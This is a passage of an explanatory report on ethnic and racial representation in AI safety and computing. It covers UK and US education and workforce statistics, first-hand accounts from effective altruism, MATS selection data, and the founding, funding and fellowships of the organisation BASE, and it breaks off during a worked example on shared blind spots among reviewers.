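British universities send records on their students and staff to the Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA). EngineeringUK, a charity that promotes engineering careers, published two reports in 2026. *Engineering & Technology in Higher Education* breaks down the student records by subject, while *Engineering and Tech in Higher Education* covers engineering, technology and computing together. The UK Council for Graduate Education's *Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion in Postgraduate Study 2022/23* gives figures for research students in all subjects. The Royal Society's *Ethnicity and Disability STEM data for academic staff in higher education* (2024) covers academics in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine (STEM).

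The figures for IT specialists come from the Labour Force Survey, as analysed in *Ethnicity and IT employment* by BCS, the professional body for computing. Those for AI jobs come from Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025*, which the government commissioned.

| Population | Year | All minority groups | Asian | Black | Mixed | Other | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of England and Wales | 2021 | 18.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | All residents |
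| Computer science, first-degree entrants | 2023/24 | 50.2% | 27.3% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 3.8% | Home students |
| AI, first-degree entrants | 2023/24 | 49.5% | 27.2% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | Home students |
| Computer science, postgraduate entrants | 2023/24 | 38.2% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 5.6% | 4.1% | Home students |
| AI, postgraduate entrants | 2023/24 | 41.7% | 22.2% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 3.9% | Home students |
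| Engineering, technology and computing, research students | 2023/24 | 31.1% of men, 33.3% of women | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Home students |
| All subjects, research students | 2022/23 | At most 26% | 9% | 5% | 4% | Not shown | Home students |
| STEM academics | 2022/23 | 24% | 15% | 3% | 3% | 3% | All nationalities |
| IT specialists | 2023 | 21% | Not shown | 3% | 2% | Not shown | All nationalities |
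| AI jobs | 2025 | 27% | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | All nationalities |

The census is a poor baseline for new students because it includes pensioners, and older people in Britain are less ethnically diverse than young people. Among students starting degrees outside engineering and technology, 14.2% are Asian and 9.7% are Black. Both shares are still higher in computer science. *Female computing students in UK closed the gap on men in 2024*, published by CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies, gives similar figures for computing from 2024 admissions data, with 24% Asian and 14% Black.

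The computer science figures for postgraduates combine master's and doctoral students, but most are master's students. According to EngineeringUK's subject breakdown, only 1,440 of the 18,240 postgraduate entrants in 2023/24 were starting research degrees. Master's courses recruit more heavily from overseas, so research students make up a larger share of the home intake, but probably only about one in seven. If 5% of those research students were Black, as in all subjects combined, a Black share of 11.4% among the master's students would produce the published 10.5%.

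The academic figures are also only a rough guide to computing, because ethnic composition varies widely between STEM subjects. In 2022/23, minority ethnic groups made up 41% of academics in engineering and technology but 8% in veterinary science.

The AI survey is the closest in subject to the AI safety field but the weakest statistically. Gardiner & Theobald invited 3,940 organisations and received 119 responses, 96 of which covered ethnicity. Half of the respondents were in Greater London, where 35% of IT specialists are from minority ethnic groups, so the 27% for AI jobs is not evidence that AI employers are more diverse than other technology employers. People from minority ethnic groups also held 27% of AI jobs in the 2020 survey, and they held 23% of senior AI jobs in 2025.

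The same survey found that 41% of the organisations had nobody from an ethnic minority in an AI job. However, 45% of the respondents had fewer than ten employees, and a small team can easily have no ethnic minority members by chance. A firm that picked three AI staff at random from a workforce that was 27% minority ethnic would pick nobody from an ethnic minority about 39% of the time.

*Quantifying the Ethnic Diversity Dividend in Mathematical Sciences and AI* (2026), from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, reports that minority ethnic groups make up 14.8% of workers who use mathematical sciences, compared with 19.5% of the working-age population. This seems to contradict the BCS figures, but the two sources cover different jobs and use different baselines. The institute's definition of such work covers about 15% of all British jobs, including many in finance, health and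 infrastructure. Its baseline is everyone of working age, employed or not, whereas BCS compares IT specialists with people in work, 16% of whom are from minority ethnic groups. Against the BCS baseline, most of the institute's gap would disappear.

### What "ethnic minority" conceals

Minority ethnic people are overrepresented in British IT, and the Indian group accounts for the whole difference. In 2023, Indian people made up 9% of IT specialists and 4% of the overall workforce. All other minority ethnic groups together made up 12% of both.

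BCS's figures for 2020 separate more groups. The table compares them with the 2021 census, rounded to whole percentages.

| Group | Residents of England and Wales | UK workforce | IT specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Pakistani and Bangladeshi | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Chinese | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Black | 4% | 3% | 2% |

Pakistani and Bangladeshi people appear proportionately represented in IT compared with the workforce, but their share of IT workers is only about half their share of the population. A smaller proportion of them are in paid work, partly because these groups include many children, and the workforce comparison does not account for this. The figures are also small enough for rounding to matter, since a published 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%.

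Black people were somewhat underrepresented in IT in 2023, making up 3% of IT specialists and 4% of the overall workforce. A study by BCS and Coding Black Females, a network of technology professionals, estimated that IT would need another 20,000 Black women to match their share of the workforce (Engineering Council, *Thousands of black women missing from the IT industry*).

The category "Black" also combines groups with different records in education. EngineeringUK found that Black Caribbean students were the only minority ethnic group consistently underrepresented at every level of degree across engineering, technology and computing. A computing department could therefore have three times as many Black students as would be proportionate to the national population, but very few from Caribbean families. Black African students were 6% of all home students in 2019/20 but 3% of research students,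 according to HESA's *Higher Education Student Data 2019/20*. The corresponding shares for Pakistani students were 4% and 2%.

### From first degree to academic post

The Black share falls at each step from a first degree in computer science to an academic career. It is 13.3% among new undergraduates and 10.5% among new postgraduates. Across all subjects, 8% of taught postgraduate students and 5% of research students are Black. Among STEM academics, the share is 3%.

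In computer science, the Asian share falls more steeply than the Black share between the first degree and postgraduate study, from 27.3% to 18.1%. But across all subjects it falls only slightly between taught and research degrees, from 11% to 9%, and it is higher, at 15%, among STEM academics. Much of that apparent recovery probably comes from overseas recruitment, because the staff figures include foreign nationals while the student figures exclude overseas students. Advance HE (2024), a charity that works with universities, found that 39.7% of university staff from abroad were from minority ethnic groups, compared with 12.9% of British staff.

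As in the American figures, older academics may reflect a less diverse generation of students. This explanation fits Asian academics better than Black academics. Asian academics are 22% of STEM academics under 35 and 15% of those of all ages. The Black share is about 2.6% among the under-35s and 2.8% overall, so there is no sign yet of a more diverse generation replacing an older one. The Black share of under-35s has still risen from 1.8% in 2018/19 (Joice and Tetlow, 2020, *Baselines for Improving STEM Participation*, for the Royal Society).

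Joice and Tetlow found no sizeable drop in the minority ethnic share between first degrees and postgraduate study in STEM. But they counted taught and research degrees together, which could have hidden a drop at the doctoral level. They did find a later drop among Black and mixed-race postgraduates, who were less likely than Asian postgraduates to enter academic jobs.

Degree results may explain part of that fall, since competition for funded doctoral places favours students with top marks. Across engineering, technology and computing, 44.4% of white graduates get first-class degrees, compared with 23.2% of Black graduates. Computer science has about 27 new Black undergraduates for every 100 white ones. If both groups completed their degrees at the same rate and got first-class degrees at the rates above, there would be about 14 Black first-class graduates for every 100 white ones. Black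 students are also the most likely to leave STEM degrees without a qualification.

The gap is largest at professor level. About 3% of Black STEM academics are professors (roughly 100 people), compared with 13% of white STEM academics (roughly 12,000). Joice and Tetlow found that minority ethnic academics as a whole were less likely to hold senior posts than white academics of similar age, so age alone does not explain the difference.

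In computing alone, Times Higher Education reported that minority ethnic people made up a third of master's students, a fifth of doctoral students and 12% of professors in 2011–12. The share falls with seniority, as it does in the recent STEM figures. However, these percentages are a poor guide to today's recruits, because students who started degrees that year could now be well into research careers.

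### Researchers from abroad

Since 2021/22, according to the London School of Economics, the Higher Education Statistics Agency's rules have limited universities' submissions on ethnicity to UK-domiciled students, meaning those who lived in the country before their course began. Domicile is different from nationality, so a French citizen who went to school in London counts as UK-domiciled, while a British citizen who grew up in Singapore does not.

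The rule leaves out more than half of the people most likely to become researchers. In engineering, technology and computing, 52.2% of research students come from outside the UK and the European Union, as do 75.3% of taught postgraduates. Among first-degree entrants in AI, the figure is 41.3%.

Research groups in London recruit from this wider pool, so home-student figures are a poor benchmark for them. Suppose half of a group trained in Britain and 32% of that half were minority ethnic, in line with home research students. If the other half came mostly from China and India and were 80% minority ethnic, the whole group would be 56% minority ethnic. If that half instead came mostly from Germany, Poland and Australia and were 10% minority ethnic, the figure for the whole group would be 21%. Neither figure would show whether the group had treated British applicants fairly.

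The AI labour market survey has the same problem. Minority ethnic people held 27% of the AI jobs and foreign nationals also held 27%, but the survey does not report how many workers were in both groups. The minority ethnic share of British workers could be anywhere from zero, if every foreign worker was from a minority ethnic group, to about 37%, if none was. The 27% figure is therefore almost no guide to how well AI employers recruit from Britain's own minorities.

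### AI safety researchers in the United Kingdom

There is much less evidence on British AI safety researchers themselves. Neither the 2020 count of staff pages nor the published records of ARENA, MATS and the AI Security Institute break them down by ethnicity.

The remaining source is the British part of the *EA Survey 2024*, which describes race without giving percentages. Londoners, the largest group from any one city, made up only 6.7% of all respondents, or about 139 people. If 75% of them were white, the sampling margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. British respondents gave AI risk a somewhat higher priority than American respondents did, so they are slightly more relevant to the safety field, but they are not a sample of its staff.

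This evidence does not establish any ethnic group's share of the British field, or whether the field is whiter than British computing or just as diverse. Even with a reliable figure, the conclusion would depend on the comparison group. A London safety team that was 80% white would closely match both the population of England and Wales and the country's IT specialists. But its minority ethnic share of 20% would be 0.57 times that of London's IT specialists and 0.40 times that of new computer science students.

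### Why American conclusions do not carry over

In the United States, Black and Hispanic people are scarce in computing from the first degree onwards. In Britain, Black students are overrepresented when they start computer science degrees, and the shortage appears later, in research degrees, academic posts and, to a lesser extent, IT jobs. Black Caribbean students, however, are underrepresented throughout engineering, technology and computing. Asian people are numerous in computing in both countries, though in British IT this is mainly true of the Indian group. British statistics have no Hispanic category. A shortage of Black computing graduates could help to explain why an American safety team had few Black members, but it would be a poor explanation for a British team that hired people straight from first degrees. The British pattern is also an unreliable guide to the United States, where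 the Black share does not fall between the first degree and admission to a doctorate.

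## First-hand accounts of barriers, and the founding of BASE

Statistics on degrees and jobs can show at which stage a group's share falls, but not why people leave or never apply. First-hand accounts can suggest reasons, although the people who volunteer them may not be typical. The fullest collection of such accounts covers effective altruism as a whole. Lawrence Wagner, a former research manager at MATS, has given an account more specific to AI safety. He founded BASE (Black in AI Safety and Ethics) to train and connect Black researchers in the field.

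### The 2019 survey of experiences

In 2019 Vaidehi Agarwalla hosted a meetup for people of colour at an effective altruism conference in London, then ran an online survey on race and ethnicity in the movement. Agarwalla advertised the survey on the EA Forum and in three Facebook groups, one of them reserved for people who did not identify as white. Of the 94 people who agreed to share their answers, 27 identified as "non-white", the survey's term, and four were mixed-race or gave a more complicated answer. The survey had no question about what respondents worked on, so it is unclear how many were in AI safety.

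The non-white share was 29%, higher than in that year's EA Survey. David Moss, one of the EA Survey's researchers, suggested that white members might have thought the new survey was not for them. He and Agarwalla both expected the new survey to attract people with a particular interest in diversity.

Fifty-seven people described their experiences, including 16 who were non-white or mixed-race. Many of the 16 thought diversity mattered but had not been treated badly themselves. Some described subtler discomfort. One said being a very visible minority in a group made them hesitate to disagree on less important matters, for fear of seeming like the person who "doesn't get it". Another had led a discussion group on ethnic diversity in London but did not want to speak for people of colour in general.

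Three people who had worked at effective altruism organisations described bad experiences of their own. One said her manager attributed her criticisms of the organisation to sensitivity and did not engage with the argument. Another had heard a man say he thought brown women were less competent. The third often felt out of place, especially when facing a "sea of white faces" as an organiser.

Three out of 16 is 19%, with a Wilson interval from 7% to 43%. Agarwalla gives 37.5%, which does not match the survey's counts. The rate among employees could be much higher, but the survey did not record how many non-white respondents had worked at such organisations. Agarwalla suggested that staff might report more problems because the movement takes up more of their daily lives. If so, the three accounts may be more relevant to AI safety, a field of employees and trainees, than the milder experiences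 of people who only attend meetups.

Other respondents mentioned inappropriate conversations about race and IQ, and white members who mistook one person of colour for another. Impressions of the movement's diversity varied by place. One person said a San Francisco conference was one of the whitest gatherings they had attended in the Bay Area, while someone who had run a local group in Britain said the group was more ethnically diverse than the surrounding population.

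White and non-white respondents gave similar reasons for caring about diversity. Of the 86 people who answered that question, 59 chose the two most popular reasons, that the movement could be missing potential members and that it could be missing important perspectives. On average, non-white people made up 26.7% of those choosing a given reason, but they made up 34.7% of those worried about missed opportunities for impact. If about 50 people chose that reason, the difference is four people. Only white respondents raised the risk of bad publicity, which was not on the list of options. Eight people, one of them non-white, said diversity was not important.

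People were asked why ethnic diversity was important without first being asked whether they thought it was. One person called this "push polling", and Agarwalla agreed that the wording could have been more neutral. The answers are therefore better evidence of which reasons appealed to people than of how many cared about the subject.

Five respondents suggested more outreach outside Britain and the United States, and five suggested more spaces to discuss diversity. Others wanted plainer language, without terms such as "counterfactuals" and "priors", or more people of colour as speakers and leaders. One suggested recruiting through groups that already teach technical subjects to people of colour, such as Black Girls Code. One respondent, however, thought the movement should not endorse groups for particular races or genders, and another wanted any new programme to have clear goals and measurable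 outcomes because many diversity programmes fail.

The survey could not reach people who had looked at effective altruism once and not come back, or many of those who had been involved and then left. Agarwalla had heard of a few people leaving or becoming less involved, but not particularly people of colour.

Later surveys add little on race. The EA Survey's comparison of satisfaction across racial groups had too few Black respondents to be much help. In a smaller survey about members' concerns, women were more likely than men to mention diversity and inclusion, and to say the movement focused too much on AI and other long-term risks. The researchers advised even more caution about differences by race, because few people of colour had taken part. Most people of colour in the movement are Asian, so even a reliable average for the whole group could hide a different experience among Black members.

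### Wagner's letter

Wagner published his argument on the EA Forum as a letter to a friend who disagrees with him. He asks why a community working on a problem that matters to everyone has so few Black researchers. He expects the friend to blame the pipeline, as he says he once did, but he now gives three other reasons.

First, he argues that funding depends on personal introductions and trust built over years in the same few universities, forums and social circles. A Black applicant from outside those circles may be as capable as anyone else but lack a name the grantmaker recognises.

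His second reason is that fellowships often ask for a track record in AI safety, but until recently the field made almost no effort to recruit at historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which were founded to educate Black students when most other American institutions excluded them. Organisations then see few Black applicants with a track record and conclude that Black people are less interested, when they may have had less access.

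Third, he says that employers look for "culture fit", which in practice means knowing certain forum threads and thought experiments. Someone could be good at mathematics or understand the safety problem well and still fail that test.

Wagner writes that none of this requires anyone to be prejudiced, only that nobody checks where money and mentoring go. He contrasts the community's concern for future generations and hypothetical algorithms with its failure to fund Black applicants today. He ends by asking readers to look at who is missing from the last ten fellowship cohorts, and to consider whether application forms assume access that most Black applicants have not had. He also asks whether "we'd fund anyone qualified" has the same effect as favoring people like oneself.

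The letter seems to have drawn no published replies. Wagner cites no figures, but other evidence bears on each of his claims. The 2020 count of longtermist organisations gives limited support to his claim about the pipeline.

Looking at past cohorts would be a good start, but would show only who got in, not who applied. MATS has records of both for four cohorts, but they are too incomplete to settle the question for race. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* recommends tracking the figures each year and says the comparison should be cleaner after two more cohorts have gone through the centralised selection process.

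### Introductions

Wagner's claim about funding is the hardest to test, because no major AI safety funder appears to publish acceptance rates by race, or by whether applicants already knew someone on its staff. The nearest evidence comes from MATS, whose general application asks everyone for two references. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors' teams were nearly three times as likely to rank applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation as those without one.

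MATS concluded that it should be more obvious to reviewers which applicants have such a reference, because this is the easiest way to tell whether someone is already in the field. That would help a mentor with many applications to read, but it could increase the advantage of people with contacts, which Wagner complains about.

References are far from decisive, however. In a random pair of applicants who reached the mentors' stage of the empirical track, one ranked by a mentor's team and one ranked by none, MATS's statistical model would identify the ranked applicant 63% of the time using only the number and type of their references, compared with 50% for guessing. Applicants to that track also take one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill, which give people without contacts another way to show their ability.

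The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Wagner's claim, that people with connections in the field do better at MATS, a large fellowship. No one has tested whether Black applicants have fewer such connections, or whether grantmakers rely on them more than MATS does.

### Track records

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* partly tests the second claim. The summer 2026 application asked which kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, people had taken part in and for how long. In the same pairwise test, this time among all applicants, the number of kinds of activity identified the ranked applicant 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Length of involvement identified the ranked applicant 59.7% of the time among the 1,235 people who gave a usable answer.

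A long list of courses therefore helps applicants little, and newcomers to the field still have a chance. But other parts of the process, including the multiplier for relevant experience, do reward past research. MATS also found that publication records were the most consistent signal across its cohorts. Students can publish more easily at universities with large research groups, so weighing publications could disadvantage those at smaller or poorer institutions, including many HBCUs, even if publications are a good guide to ability.

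There seems to be no public record of how often AI safety organisations recruit at HBCUs. ARENA's narrow advertising fits Wagner's description. A programme could test his explanation by advertising at several HBCUs and comparing the number and quality of applications with those from similar universities where it did not advertise.

This part of the letter applies only to the United States, because Britain has no equivalent of HBCUs. But a British programme seeking more Black applicants could find plenty in ordinary computing departments.

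### "Culture fit"

Some evidence on the third claim comes from a question on the same MATS application, where applicants ranked a list of AI risks. MATS scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. The table divides applicants into five groups of roughly equal size by score.

| Group | Average score | Ranked by at least one mentor's team |
|---|---|---|
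| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Compared with applicants whose views of the risks were furthest from the reference order, those whose views were closest to it were four times as likely to be ranked. MATS treats the score as one sign of whether people are working on AI safety for the right reasons, and recommended keeping the question because it screens applicants effectively with little effort.

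The result is consistent with Wagner's view, but it has other explanations. A programme meant to reduce particular risks has good reason to prefer people who take those risks seriously, and applicants who understand the subject may both rank the risks as MATS does and have stronger research skills. The question also tests agreement about AI risks, which people can reach through papers or a course without reading a forum.

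MATS does not report the scores by race. If every applicant from some group were in the lowest two fifths of scores, and were ranked at the same rate as others there, 4.5% of them would be ranked, about half the overall rate of 8.6%. Because this assumption is extreme, differences in how applicants rank the risks could noticeably reduce a group's chances but could not alone explain its near absence.

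Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A well-trained computer scientist could therefore plausibly arrive at an interview without knowing ideas that insiders take for granted. But no employer seems to have published how it judges culture fit or how often it rejects candidates for lacking it, so the claim about hiring is untested.

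### How BASE began

BASE started in about October 2025. Wagner's co-founders were Abigail Yohannes, who had also managed research at MATS, and Krystal Jackson, a researcher on AI security and risk management at the University of California, Berkeley. Within about two months the organisation had more than 250 people in its online community, over 400 expressions of interest in a fellowship and more than 50 applications from would-be mentors. It opened applications on 16 December and received more than 50 in a day.

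The fellowship plan addressed the barriers in Wagner's letter fairly directly. Fellows would spend four weeks on structured training and eight on a research project with a mentor. BASE wanted each fellow to meet 10 to 15 people in the field they would feel comfortable contacting later, and at least 70% of fellows to finish a project and publish something about it. They would then have contacts and a track record to show other programmes. BASE also argued that existing safety teams share blind spots because their members have similar backgrounds.

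The 400 expressions of interest are evidence against the idea that hardly any Black people want to work on AI safety. BASE received them within weeks, when it had almost no history, for a programme with 20 to 40 places. But filling in an interest form takes little effort, and BASE has not published how many of the 400 later applied, how many had suitable skills, or how many had already applied to programmes such as MATS. Some may also have been more interested in AI ethics than in safety, since BASE covers both.

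The number is even less informative about the United States and the United Kingdom, because BASE recruits from several continents. From the start, it scheduled one of its two weekly reading sessions to suit North America and the other to suit West and East Africa. Its second fellowship is entirely remote and open to members of the Black and African diaspora, according to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026).

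The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that a fellowship in Cape Town on how AI systems can cooperate had ten places and accepted about one applicant in 100, which implies roughly 1,000 applicants. Demand in Africa alone is therefore high enough that all 400 people who contacted BASE could have lived outside the United States and the United Kingdom, although that is unlikely given BASE's American founders and network. A breakdown by country of residence would show how many lived in those two countries.

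Location may also help explain why these researchers are outside the field. In its launch pitch, BASE said that many of the researchers it had identified were unlikely to get money soon from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, because of "geographic distance". A researcher in Lagos and one in Atlanta may both lack introductions, but the researcher in Lagos also faces visa rules and distance from employers, which would hinder a white researcher there too.

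Attendance gives a rough idea of how many people were active. At the first paper reading of 2026, 37 people attended, about a seventh of the 250 in the online community the month before. Attendance is not a count of Black researchers, because the organisers also welcomed people who were not Black to BASE's *Paper Reading on AI Safety and Governance*, an event in the same series.

### Money

BASE first asked for $350,950 on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, to cover its first six months. It later requested a smaller amount, for technical training only, in *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its budgets.

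| | Launch request | Later request |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $350,950 | $50,000 |
| People to be trained | 30 | 40 |
| Staff, teaching and coordination | $155,400 | $23,000 |
| Stipends | $144,000 | $8,800 |
| Stipend per person | $4,800 | $220 |
| Total cost per person | About $11,700 | $1,250 |

Over twelve months, BASE raised about $15,000, or 4% of what it had requested for its launch. It had warned that with $260,000 it might have to cut its first cohort to between 10 and 15 fellows. It went ahead with 20 fellows despite raising far less, so the staff and fellows presumably did much of the work unpaid.

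Low stipends affect who can take part. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have joined for no stipend, and argues that such people might have entered the field anyway. The figure also suggests that many others need the money. A programme intended for people short of funds and computing power could lose some of them if it pays $220 for several months of weekends.

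Of the $15,000, $4,000 came from earlier campaign donations and $11,000 came through Manifund from two people. Ryan Kidd, who was on BASE's advisory board and was co-executive director of MATS, where Wagner had worked, gave $10,000. Jim Chapman gave $1,000 and wrote that he knew Wagner. All of BASE's Manifund money therefore came from people connected to its founder, which is consistent with Wagner's claim about introductions. But Wagner is a Black applicant with good connections, and those connections brought in only a small part of what he asked for.

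The shortfall does not show that funders discriminated. At its launch, BASE was applying to Coefficient Giving and to two other funders of work on AI risk, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of the $15,000 came from them, but there is no public record of whether they rejected BASE, had yet to decide or never received a completed application. New organisations of all kinds often raise less than they ask for. A fair comparison would need the funding results of other training programmes with similar budgets, staff and track records, and no one appears to have collected those results.

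### The first cohort

Robert Amanfu, BASE's technical director and a data scientist who had worked at Stripe and Capital One, gave the twenty fellows of the first cohort their technical training in 2026. He taught the ARENA curriculum to them and to eight members of a separate study group. BASE has since spread the five-week course over 12 weeks of part-time online study, with live sessions on Sundays, so that people can take it without leaving their jobs or moving. One working professional wrote that she had wanted exactly this kind of slower course, with experienced teaching assistants.

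BASE aimed for at least 80% of fellows to complete the fellowship and at least 60% to move on to an internship, a job or another fellowship. It does not seem to have published the first cohort's results for any of its targets. In its request for $50,000, BASE lists dropping out as a main risk and warns that some participants may not become skilled enough to move into safety research.

With twenty fellows, even complete results would be imprecise. If 12 moved on, meeting the 60% target, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 39% to 78%. It would also be unclear how many of the 12 would have done so without BASE. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* says this is a problem for the whole field, since nobody seems to have answered a public call in January 2024 to find out what proportion of fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. BASE could get a rough answer by following up applicants who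 narrowly missed a place.

Adding a small number of people could still change the field's composition. If 11 people in a field of 1,100 were Black, or 1%, another 12 Black people would raise the share to 2.1%. The share in the United States and the United Kingdom would rise less if some of the 12 lived elsewhere.

Black in AI, an older organisation that covers AI in general, helped more than 200 prospective graduate school applicants in the 2021 admissions cycle and found that expensive entrance exams were one of the obstacles, according to the MacArthur Foundation. It then used that research to press universities to remove such barriers. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped lead the organisation, credited the work with increasing the number of Black students in an incoming computer science class. BASE could do something similar by recording where its fellows apply next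 and at which stage they are rejected. Those records would also allow a more direct test of Wagner's claims about fellowships and hiring than anything now available.

BASE's second fellowship runs from September to December 2026. Its selection process is similar to that of other programmes. Applicants submit a CV, answer questions about their research experience and take a coding or work test, and mentors make the final choice. A further technical course for twenty people is due to start in February 2027, with some teaching in person at FAR Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley.

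## The criticism that the field is too white, and the replies

People who call AI safety too white may mean that people of colour lack fair access to influential and well-paid jobs, that researchers with similar backgrounds overlook the same dangers, that a narrow group has no mandate to decide which risks matter for everyone, or that the field's ideas descend from eugenics. These criticisms rest on different facts, and changing whom the field hires could address only some of them.

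### Which critics are talking about race

Some of the best-known criticism is mainly about other kinds of narrowness, and could apply to a field of any racial make-up. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community held together by web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, whose members share moral convictions and ideas of what counts as evidence. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science in July 2023, objects to a purely technical agenda and calls for research on the people and institutions around an AI system as well. The Edinburgh Futures Institute makes a similar complaint about technologists working apart from "diverse perspectives".

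In 2019 the AI Now Institute reported a "diversity crisis" in which women and people of colour were deeply underrepresented, according to The Verge's *The artificial intelligence field is too white and too male, researchers say*. The institute's report covered the AI industry and universities in general, not AI safety.

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described effective altruism as "an overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. This is only partly true of the movement's members. In that year's EA Survey, 78% of those who stated their race were white and about 69% of respondents were men, so white men would have been about 54% of respondents if race and gender were unrelated. The description fits the leadership better, since people of colour held 4% of leadership roles in the 2020 count of longtermist organisations.

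The fullest recent criticism on racial grounds comes from Silva, who did most of the work during a BASE fellowship, and Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. They argue that AI safety treats harm to Black people as mere "bias" and reserves the word "catastrophe" for threats to everyone. Their evidence comes from the content of research papers and company policies, and they did not count the field's staff.

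### Access to influential work

Wagner's letter, which discusses introductions, track records and "culture fit", is the most direct published argument that Black researchers lack fair access to the field. Silva and Oduro point out that AI companies, government institutes and research nonprofits now decide which risks to test for, which measurements count as progress and which failures require action. People who cannot get jobs there miss out on salaries and also have little say in those decisions.

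The usual reply is that AI safety reflects the demographics of computer science and shouldn't be blamed for who studies computing. One proponent gave a deliberately simplified example in which about 80% of the best technical researchers would be men and 65% would be white, given the fields they come from. On this view, encouraging a wider range of people to study computing is worthwhile, but people outside AI safety should do it.

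The principle is reasonable, but the 65% figure is too high for the United States. In the latest Taulbee figures, which exclude foreign students, white people received 57.9% of computer science doctorates. They hold at most 51.9% of software development jobs. A recruiter who expected the field to be 65% white would see nothing unusual about a team much whiter than the people qualified to join it.

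Rethink Priorities has considered more modest targets than matching the world's population, including matching the racial and ethnic makeup of people with doctorates in science and technology, or of staff at research institutes such as RAND or Brookings. A defender of that approach accepted that AI safety inherits a lack of diversity from other fields, but argued that it is also less diverse than those fields in some areas, and that recruiters should take some responsibility for both problems. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts and partly about how much responsibility employers have for problems that begin before they recruit.

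Another objection is that the word "white" overlooks the field's Asian members. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research in general as dominated by White and Asian men. If AI safety had the same composition as American software developers, it would be about half white and about two-fifths Asian, and calling it overwhelmingly white would be wrong, though it would still have few Black or Hispanic members. The objection is weaker for the longtermist organisations counted in 2020, where the Asian share was further below its level in American computing, in percentage points, than any other group's.

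Another reply is that hiring for work this urgent should be based on skill alone. Opponents of racial targets fear that employers will make token appointments, and one recalled being told that an organisation could not hire the best candidate because he was a white man and it had a diversity quota. US and UK law generally forbids employers from choosing between candidates by race, with limited exceptions such as a tie-break between equally qualified people in Britain.

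An organisation that selects on skill still has to decide where to look for it. In *On applause lights and costly counters*, two people who disagreed about diversity work agreed that an organisation can do little to increase diversity once applications are in, short of distorting its standards. That is an argument for advertising more widely beforehand. To illustrate roughly, if the 400 people who expressed interest in BASE's first fellowship had applied to MATS and received offers at its usual rate of 5.7%, there would have been about 23 more fellows chosen by the same standard. The true number could be much lower, since many of the 400 might never have applied.

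BASE argues that wider recruitment also directly improves safety, because experienced people the field fails to recruit are likely to take jobs making AI more capable instead. This is plausible for machine-learning engineers with offers from AI companies, but less plausible for lawyers or policy researchers. BASE gives no figures on what its applicants would otherwise do.

The access criticism needs evidence that a group makes up a smaller share of people hired in AI safety than of people with the relevant skills. A gap between the field and the national population is not enough. If the field's racial composition matched that of computer science graduates, there would be little sign that it had added barriers of its own, and attention would shift to schools and universities. Even then, the field could be hiring a group's applicants at a lower rate if that group applied in disproportionately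 large numbers.

If the AI safety field in Britain had the same ethnic mix as new computer science students, Black people would be heavily overrepresented compared with their share of the population, though Black Caribbean people could still be scarce.

### What effective altruism organisations have tried

Organisations in effective altruism have made many attempts to recruit and keep a wider range of people, though few were specific to AI safety. In 2016 the organisers of EA Global, the movement's main conference, began trying harder to invite a varied set of speakers, and meetups for people of colour started around 2018. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conference, published its position on diversity and inclusion and hired Sky Mayhew, who had researched diversity programmes at a university.

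Open Philanthropy then ran a scholarship from 2021 to 2023 for international students admitted to leading American and British universities. In 2023 the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford held a free four-day workshop for students from underrepresented groups. That same year the charity Magnify Mentoring, which originally supported women, non-binary and trans people, ran a pilot that also included people of colour and people from poorer countries.

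Employers also changed how they hired. Some asked staff to suggest candidates from underrepresented groups and then approached those people, advertised beyond the movement's own websites, or gave more weight to trial tasks than to credentials. Several hid applicants' names in the early stages, but no more people from underrepresented groups got through. One employer kept vacancies open until it had suitable candidates from these groups, but stopped after its programmes struggled for long periods without enough staff.

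Some organisations say their staff have become more diverse, though their leaders may not have. They give few before-and-after figures by race, so outsiders cannot tell which methods worked. Staff of colour have pointed out that many diversity efforts focus on gender because the organisations employ so few people of colour.

In the summer of 2020, many American institutions were making statements about racial justice, and organisations in the movement debated whether to do the same. Some members thought the movement took social justice too lightly, while others feared that such statements would discourage open argument. Some people left groups and websites over the dispute.

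Feedback from EA Global attendees, published in 2023, showed no statistically significant racial differences in how welcome they felt or how strongly they would recommend the event. But it may have missed people who felt unwelcome at an earlier event and didn't come back.

### Shared blind spots

BASE argues that because existing safety teams have similar backgrounds, they risk "correlated errors in threat modeling", meaning that several people tend to make the same mistakes when identifying what could go wrong. Organisations often rely on several reviewers to catch what one person misses, and that works poorly if they all miss the same things.

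An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Five reviewers each miss 20% of dangers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given danger is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If 10% of dangers instead fall into a blind spot that all five share, and each reviewer still misses 20% overall, that chance rises to about 10%. The table shows the effect of replacing one of the five with a newcomer who also misses 20% of dangers.

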